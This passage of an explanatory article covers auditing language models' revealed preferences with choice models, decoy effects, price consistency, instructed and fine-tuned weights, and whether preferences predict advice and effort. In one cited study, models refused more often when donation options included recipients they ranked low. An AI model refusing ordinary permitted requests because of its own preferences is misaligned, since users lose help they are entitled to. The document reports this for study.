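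Having a sibling in the set raised the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the other sibling by 0.10 on average, enough to turn an even choice into 52.5% against 47.5%. Pooling prompts may explain part of this, since siblings tend to do well on the same prompts. Comparing choices within each prompt cut the average to 0.03, which was not significant, though GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek still showed increases of 0.12 each.

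Claude Haiku 5.5 differed from the other judges when the siblings were a larger and a smaller model. The larger one gained from the outsider, and the estimated λ was 1.21, outside the range in which a nested logit model remains a random utility model. This looks a little like a decoy effect, because the smaller sibling's answer is often a weaker version of the larger one's. It needs a direct test, because it is one result among eight combinations of judge and sibling type.

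### Why the effects come and go in people

Decoy effects are common in human experiments, and researchers have also reported them in monkeys, honeybees and slime moulds, but they are easily disrupted. Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, in *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, note that very few people show all three effects in one experiment, and that changing the layout or order of the options can cancel or reverse them. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes similarly mixed results for visual choices, including some reversals.

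Trueblood and colleagues attribute the differences to which options people compare. In their model, spending more time on similar options produces all three effects, while spending more time on dissimilar ones reverses the decoy and compromise effects. Experiments with 317 people supported this account.

The decoy effect also seems to be much stronger when people see abstract, stylized options than when they see natural ones. The hiring choices were highly stylized, with two candidates described by two numbers each, so the results may overstate a decoy's effect among full CVs. An audit of a booking assistant should therefore use complete listings in the format the assistant normally reads.

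### Running the test

As in the transitivity tests, the rooms in a pair should be closely matched, so that a third option has the greatest chance of changing the result. Each set of three should again be shown in every order, which takes six versions. Position effects measured in pairs may not apply to longer lists. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, listing a product first made GPT-5 17 points more likely to choose it in pairs but 31 points less likely in sets of three.

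The decoy should be near Room A in half of the sets of three and near Room B in the rest. Suppose the results are:

| Options | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | – |
| A, B and a decoy near A | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| A, B and a decoy near B | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Trueblood and colleagues measure the relative choice share of the target. They add up the target's shares from both decoy conditions and divide by the combined shares of target and competitor, which here gives (52 + 50) / (52 + 50 + 40 + 38) = 57%. A value above 50% indicates a decoy effect and a violation of IIA. The evidence against regularity is much weaker, because A's share rose by only two points and B's didn't rise at all.

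Detecting a violation of regularity takes many answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in an option's share from 50% to 55%, the researcher needs nearly 1,600 independent answers to the pairs and the same number to the sets of three. Detecting a rise to 60% takes nearly 400 of each.

Lapses can hide a violation of regularity. If a model picks at random in 30% of tasks, those tasks add 15 percentage points to each room's share in a pair but only 10 in a set of three, so adding a third room seems to take five points from each of the other two. Comparing the two decoy conditions with each other avoids most of this problem because both have three options. Bakshi and colleagues compared sets of three for the same reason. That comparison tests only IIA, so the researcher also needs to estimate the lapse rate before concluding that regularity holds.

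The same design can test for compromise effects if the researcher replaces the decoys with an extreme room on each side. To test for similarity effects, the researcher adds a room nearly identical to A or one nearly identical to B.

A third room can also give the model information about prices. If a $280 harbour room appears next to the $260 one, the model might infer that harbour rooms usually cost more and that $260 is a bargain. Stating the normal price of each room type in every prompt would reduce this effect and show how much of the shift remains.

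### When the choice set belongs in the formula

If the only violation is a similarity effect, nested or mixed logit may be enough. Decoy and compromise effects usually require a formula in which an option's appeal depends on the other options on the list. Economists and marketing researchers have developed several such formulas for human choices.

In the contextual concavity model, an option earns utility for how far it is above the worst level in the choice set:

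Uᵢ = Σₖ (wₖ · (xᵢₖ − worstₖ))^c + εᵢ

The subscript k labels the attributes, which are scored so that higher is better. The value of c is below 1, so each point adds less than the one before. With c = 0.5 and a weight of 1, the first point of comfort above the worst room adds 1 and the second adds 0.41. The value of a point depends on the worst room shown, so a weight has no fixed value in money.

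The random regret model assumes that the chooser tries to avoid regretting the options it rejects. The regret from choosing option i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ ln(1 + exp(βₖ · (xⱼₖ − xᵢₖ)))

where j runs over the other options. The probability of choosing i is proportional to exp(−Rᵢ). A weight here is the most that one more point of shortfall against one rival can add to regret. In pairs, the model gives exactly the same probabilities as logit, because ln(1 + exp(z)) − ln(1 + exp(−z)) = z. No experiment with pairs alone can tell the two apart. A researcher can instead estimate the weights from pairs once, put them into both formulas and see which better predicts the sets of three.

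The relative advantage model keeps the ordinary utility β·xᵢ and adds a bonus from comparing the option with each rival. In a simple version, the bonus is a parameter θ times the option's weighted advantages over the rival, divided by the sum of its weighted advantages and disadvantages. The weights keep their usual meaning when θ is zero. Otherwise, improving an attribute also changes the bonuses, so the ratio of two weights no longer gives the full trade-off.

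This table shows the results of applying each formula to the rooms with scores for location and comfort. The logit, random regret and relative advantage models use weights of 0.5 per point, and θ is 1. The contextual concavity model uses the values above, and the mixed logit model uses the two kinds of answer described earlier.

| Share of Room A | A and B only | With the decoy | With the extreme room | With the twin of B |
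|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 50% | 42% | 33% | 33% |
| Mixed logit | 50% | 38% | 5% | 47% |
| Contextual concavity | 50% | 57% | 58% | 33% |
| Random regret | 50% | 55% | 62% | 23% |
| Relative advantage | 50% | 55% | 33% | 33% |

Mixed logit predicts the twin's effect well, but it also predicts that the extreme room will take nearly all of A's share, because any answer that favours location now goes to the extreme room. Random regret predicts strong decoy and compromise effects, but it predicts that the twin will reduce A's share even more than logit does. The simple relative advantage model produces no compromise effect unless large disadvantages count disproportionately more than small ones. Describing a language model that shows all three effects would require a formula that combines features of these choice models.

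A model may also respond only to the ranking of the options on each attribute, as the ABxLab shopping results suggested. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule that scores each option by its rank on each attribute, weighted by the attention that attribute gets. With only A and B, each room ranks first on one attribute and last on the other. The decoy ranks between them on location, which pushes B down to third, while A stays second on comfort, so A gains relative to B. The extreme room has no such effect, because A is then second on both attributes while B and the extreme room each have a first and a third. The weights in this rule measure attention and can't be converted into dollars, because a $1 difference in price counts as much as a $100 one.

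Context may also change the attribute weights themselves. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* tested this by changing how sentences described the purchase instead of adding options. Describing a purchase as a treat rather than as routine more than doubled the average rate at which its twelve models chose the premium product. According to the theory behind the experiment, this should happen because the models give less weight to price and more to quality. Among the ten models for which the researchers could measure both sensitivities, only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence showed both changes. A formula developed for people can therefore predict the direction of a language model's choices and still be wrong about the weights behind them. Researchers should interpret its weights only if it predicts new choice sets better than a plain logit model.

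## Checking the weights against other questions and later behaviour

Suppose a logit model predicts 90% of a booking assistant's choices between new pairs of rooms, and its weights imply that a harbour view is worth $60. A hotel then asks the same assistant for the most a traveller would pay for each room, and the answers imply that the view is worth only $20. Testing the model on new pairs couldn't have revealed this discrepancy, because those choices came from the same kind of question as the choices used to estimate the weights.

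The weights for question type q are β + δ_q, where β is common to all question types and δ_q is specific to type q. A choice experiment estimates β + δ_choice. Held-out choices depend on the same sum, so they can confirm that the estimate of the sum is good, but they provide no information about β alone. A researcher can learn more by giving a model weights that are known in advance, asking about the same options in a different way, or observing what the model does when nobody asks it to choose.

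### Giving a model known weights

A simple first check, which needs no language model, is to simulate a chooser with known weights, say −0.02 per dollar and +1.2 for the view, and confirm that the analysis recovers them. This catches mistakes in the code and the design, but it doesn't test whether a language model follows the logit formula, as the simulated chooser does.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new weights by fine-tuning them, that is, training them further on examples. They invented 100 agents, each with its own type of decision. One agent, Macbeth, always chose between condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each agent's five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50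 choices per agent but did not state the weights.

Each fine-tuned model then made 50 new choices for every agent, and the researchers fitted logit models to those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Some of the gap from a perfect correlation is probably sampling error, since 50 choices are not many for estimating five weights, and the rest may be incomplete learning.

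This is good evidence that choices can recover known weights. But the training examples and the test had the same format, so it doesn't show that the weights carry over to other questions.

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so common sense about what buyers like can't explain the result. Training on choices alone changed the models' answers to a different question, which suggests that the choices and the reports have something in common. The link is loose, though, since a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

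In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of weights that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new types of decision, in which the models relied on their own assumptions about each agent, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. They leave open whether the models examine their own workings or whether learning to make certain choices also teaches a model to describe itself accordingly.

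### Setting the weights by instruction

An auditor who can't fine-tune a model can put the weights in the prompt, for example by stating that a harbour view is worth $60 to the traveller. The model should then switch to the room without the view when the view adds more than $60 to the price. A mismatch between the stated and estimated weights is harder to interpret than it would be with fine-tuning, because either the model didn't follow the instruction or the method didn't detect that it had.

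Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ran this kind of test on medical decisions. GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The weights were the penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. Because the best decision also depends on how likely the disease is, the researchers asked each model for that probability in a separate query.

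Suppose the model gives the disease a 20% probability, and the losses are 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. Ruling out the disease then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and deferring is best at 0.5. If the loss for a missed disease were only 2, ruling it out would be best, with an expected loss of 0.4. Many such decisions together show which ratios between the losses fit a model's behaviour.

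When the prompt specified the costs, the estimated ratios usually moved towards them. Some stopped short, some overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way, most often with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting most often came close to the specified costs.

To find out whether the models or the method fell short, Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each instruction would reduce the total cost of errors. Predictions that assumed full obedience had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions, compared with 0.91 for predictions based on costs re-estimated from the new decisions. The researchers conclude that the models adopted the instructed costs imperfectly and that the estimates captured what they did instead. However, the 0.91 is inflated because the re-estimated costs come from the same decisions whose results they predict. Estimating the costs on half of the cases and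 predicting the other half would be a fairer test.

Abels and colleagues described 23 sets of priorities in words, such as caring only about one's own earnings or only about the environment. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.87 to 0.92 in their three games and 0.83 in standard choice tasks from behavioural economics. Many of the intended weights were at the extremes, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The estimates were less precise for weights in between. Across the games, intended weights on money of 0.33 and 0.50 gave average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

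The estimated weight also depended on the game. A purely environmental persona should have had an environmental weight of 1, but the average estimates across the three games were 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42. The lowest came from a game about sharing a resource that can run out. Taking less can both protect the environment and raise a player's own earnings, so those choices may not separate the two motives well. Similarly, a hotel audit might easily distinguish a budget traveller from a luxury one, but not someone who would pay $40 for a view from someone who would pay $60.

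### Pricing rooms alone and in pairs

If a language model has one dollar value for each room, its answers should be consistent however a researcher asks for that value. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with two types of question. One asked for the most a user would pay for a single item. The other showed two items with their prices and asked how much to raise or lower the second price to make the user indifferent between them.

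The price-difference test compares a model's separate valuations of two options with its direct comparison of them. Suppose a city-view room costs $200 and a harbour-view room costs $260. Asked about each room alone, the model answers that the traveller would pay up to $230 for the city view and $310 for the harbour view. The traveller would then gain $30 from the city room and $50 from the harbour room, so the harbour price could rise by $20 before the traveller became indifferent between them. But when shown both rooms together, the model answers that the harbour room would have to be $10 cheaper for the traveller to be indifferent. The two answers are $30 apart, or 13% of the rooms' average price, and imply that the traveller prefers different rooms.

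The path test uses only the paired question but adds a room in between, such as a garden-view room at $230. Suppose the model answers that the garden room's price could rise by $10 to match the city room, and that the harbour room would have to be $5 cheaper to match the garden room. Together, these answers make the harbour room $5 better than the city room, while the direct answer made it $10 worse. The gap is $15, or 6.5% of the average price.

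Both tests assume only that each item has a fixed value in dollars and that its price is subtracted from that value in full, so they need no assumptions about attributes. Ford and colleagues applied them to flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of the user for each. Every model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. The dollar columns in this table show the typical (root-mean-square) error that remained after the researchers gave every item the value that best fitted all the answers. The brackets show that error as a share of the average price. The last two columns show how often a test found a statistically significant gap.

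| Model | Flights | Apartments, per month | Hotels, per night | Price-difference test | Path test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 85% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 83% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 65% | 40% |
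| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 88% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 42% | 6% |

Qwen had the fewest significant gaps, probably because its answers varied too much for 15 repeats to confirm more, rather than because it was the most consistent. Its error on flights was as large as any other model's.

The hotel errors are much larger than the others, partly because of the design. For each description of the user, the researchers fitted 19 flight values to 38 questions but only three hotel values to 23, so they had fewer values to adjust to reduce disagreements. If the disagreements were spread evenly, this would make the hotel error only about a third larger than the flight error. The hotels also differed widely, with ratings of 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and prices of $100, $550 or $1,000, so some comparisons required adjustments of hundreds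 of dollars.

Most of the gaps didn't change which offer the model favoured. Its answers to the two types of question clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. An assistant could therefore rank most of these offers the same way with either type of question and still give unreliable dollar amounts.

Splitting a change into smaller steps widened the gap. In a separate test with four paths, GPT-OSS 120B's average gap grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. One possible cause is rounding, since small errors in the same direction add up over many steps.

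Some of the disagreement could be reasonable, because a model may infer quality from price, and the paired question lists two prices while the single-item question lists none. Mentioning the listed price in both types of question would show how much of the gap this explains. Ford and colleagues didn't ask the models to choose, so their experiment doesn't show whether dollar values from a logit model would agree with either type of answer.

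### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Psychologists have compared choices with prices since 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices can conflict with the prices they put on the same options. They used pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found these preference reversals again in a 1973 study in Las Vegas.

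A common explanation is that asking for an answer in dollars increases the weight on the attribute measured in dollars. Suppose the safer gamble is an 80% chance of $10 and the riskier one is a 20% chance of $40. Both pay $8 on average, but the riskier gamble has four times the prize and a quarter of the chance of winning. Let utility be a weighted sum of the logarithms of the chance and the prize. If the weights are 1.5 on the chance and 1 on the prize when choosing, the safer gamble's utility is higher by 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69, and a logit model chooses it 67% of the time. If the two weights are swapped when pricing, the safer gamble gets the higher price only 33% of the time.

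A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same pattern. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. The models chose between the gambles in each pair and named a selling price for each gamble, all in separate conversations. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repeats, this took 25,920 calls.

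The experiment measured how often a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices ranked the gambles differently. If c is the share of choices that go to the safer gamble and v is the share of price comparisons it wins, this inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The results for the main prompt format, averaged over the four models, were:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
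|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble chosen, riskier one priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Riskier gamble chosen, safer one priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

The total alone is weak evidence, because a model that answered at random would score 50%. But random answers would split evenly between the two directions, and these did not. The difference between the first two rows equals c − v, so at the lowest setting the models chose the safer gamble 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher, and at the highest setting 20 points more often. The models were rarely inconsistent on pairs with a dominated gamble, which suggests that they understood the task.

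This resembles the human pattern, but the human studies asked the same person for both the choice and the prices. Using separate conversations allows another explanation. Suppose a model values the safer gamble at $5 and the riskier one at $4 in 60% of conversations, and the safer one at $3 and the riskier one at $6 in the rest. It then chooses the safer gamble 60% of the time. But when the two prices come from different conversations, the safer gamble has the higher price only if its price is $5 and the riskier one's is $4, which happens 36% of the time. The two percentages differ even though the model's choice and prices agree within every conversation. Asking for the choice and both prices in one conversation would test this explanation, although the earlier answers might then influence the later ones.

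### From choices to advice and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five unnamed frontier models and 72 possible donation recipients. They ranked the recipients using each model's pairwise preferences, and also had the models rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

The preferences also predicted the models' advice, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two recipients to donate to and 0.80 to 0.91 when a user asked how to divide $100,000. These questions are close to the original one, so some agreement is unsurprising. Refusals are a more independent test, because a model that refuses isn't ranking anything. All five models refused more often when the options included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

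The models' rankings of recipients did not consistently predict the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked that recipient highly, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks in which the models acted as agents.

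Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

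The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

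If the preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice the difference.

| Comparison | Wins for the version named first | Significant positive effects among 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
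| Preferred outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for maximum effort, against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 95% interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help.

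The results for the harmful outcomes show that the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund. But the researchers picked those outcomes themselves, expecting that training had taught the models to avoid them. The ranked outcomes were mostly numbers of lives saved, so even the low-ranked ones were usually good.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking isn't evidence of something that motivates a model. That seems right for these tasks, but it doesn't make the ranking meaningless. People have limited energy, so they save effort for what they care about. A model that has learned to do equally good work for every user would show no incentive effect, however stable its ranking. A booking assistant might recommend the harbour view every time and answer questions about the city-view room just as carefully.

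Abels and colleagues' games test whether the weights hold when a model's actions affect others. Without a persona, their three models gave another player's earnings about as much weight as their own in the standard choice tasks, but almost none in the games. In the final rounds, the models earned more for themselves than the weights from the choice tasks predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, because there are no later rounds to plan for. However, the prompt disclosed the fixed rule that the other player would follow, which may have made that player seem more like a program than a person.

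Estimates from one game carried over to the others much better. With the personas, these estimates usually predicted choices in a new game at least as accurately as the assumption that the model followed its instructions perfectly.

### A stable core or a new answer each time

These results could mean that a model has no preferences until someone asks a question, so each type of question has its own weights. Many psychologists came to see human preferences this way, partly because of Lichtenstein and Slovic's work on preference reversals. The results could also mean that a model has a stable core β, and each type of question adds a bias δ_q.

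Two types of question aren't enough to decide between these readings. If the estimated value of the view is $60 from choices and $20 from prices, someone who believes in a stable core can always attribute the difference to bias. The readings imply different results for a third type of question. If there is a useful core, the value from the third type should be close to the other two.

The fine-tuning experiment is the best evidence for a core, because the researchers instilled the weights themselves and then found traces of them in a different type of answer. The transfer between games also supports a core, as does the donation study, in which one ranking predicted direct rankings, advice and refusals.

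The gambles support the constructed reading, because the disagreement went in the direction that a change of weights would produce. Yamin and colleagues found more evidence for this reading when they added a probability of disease to the prompt. The implied costs of a missed disease and a false alarm changed substantially, even when the probability was the model's own estimate from a separate query. A better probability should improve a model's decisions without changing how it weighs these errors against each other. Predictions of the benefit from adding the true probability had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit when they held the costs fixed, and 0.75 when they used the new costs.

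Context can also change the choices when the options and answer format stay the same. The effect of calling a purchase a treat in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* may be sensible, since a treat is a different purpose. The 36% increase in premium choices when the user paid with a gift card instead of a checking account is harder to defend. The gap between stated and revealed values that Mahajan and colleagues measured also depended heavily on whether the models could give a neutral answer.

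Overall, the evidence fits a rough core of preferences better than an exact one. The order of options often stays the same when the question changes, but dollar amounts and ratios of weights often differ. Even the order can change when the options are close, as the gambles were, or when the setting shifts from a survey to a game.

### What an auditor can report

An auditor can estimate how far a dollar value carries over by asking several types of question. Suppose five types give these values for a harbour view:

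| | Values from five types of question | Average | 95% range for a sixth type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | $40, $50, $55, $60, $70 | $55 | $21 to $89 |
| Assistant 2 | −$10, $20, $60, $90, $115 | $55 | −$99 to $209 |

The ranges rest on the strong assumption that the five types are a random sample from a normal distribution of possible questions. They still show that the same average can be informative for one assistant and nearly useless for another. The comparison should use dollar values or other ratios, not raw weights.

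If the values are close together, the auditor can report a common value with its range. The best way to check this is to leave out one type of question at a time and predict its answers from the rest. The auditor could also correct a consistent bias. For example, if pricing questions recover only half of the known weight on a view in fine-tuned copies of a model, the auditor could double the estimate from pricing questions, after confirming on other attributes that the correction works.

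If the values are far apart, the auditor should report each one with its question: "The assistant acts as if a harbour view were worth $60 when choosing between two rooms, but values it at $20 when asked for a price." The important value is the one for the question the product uses. If the product uses both questions, for example to recommend rooms and to set bids for them, the auditor should also report how often they lead the assistant to favour different rooms.

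Neither kind of report supports a claim about how hard the assistant will work for an outcome, or what it will do as an agent on other tasks. The auditor has to measure that separately, for example by comparing the quality of the assistant's work for travellers who book different rooms.
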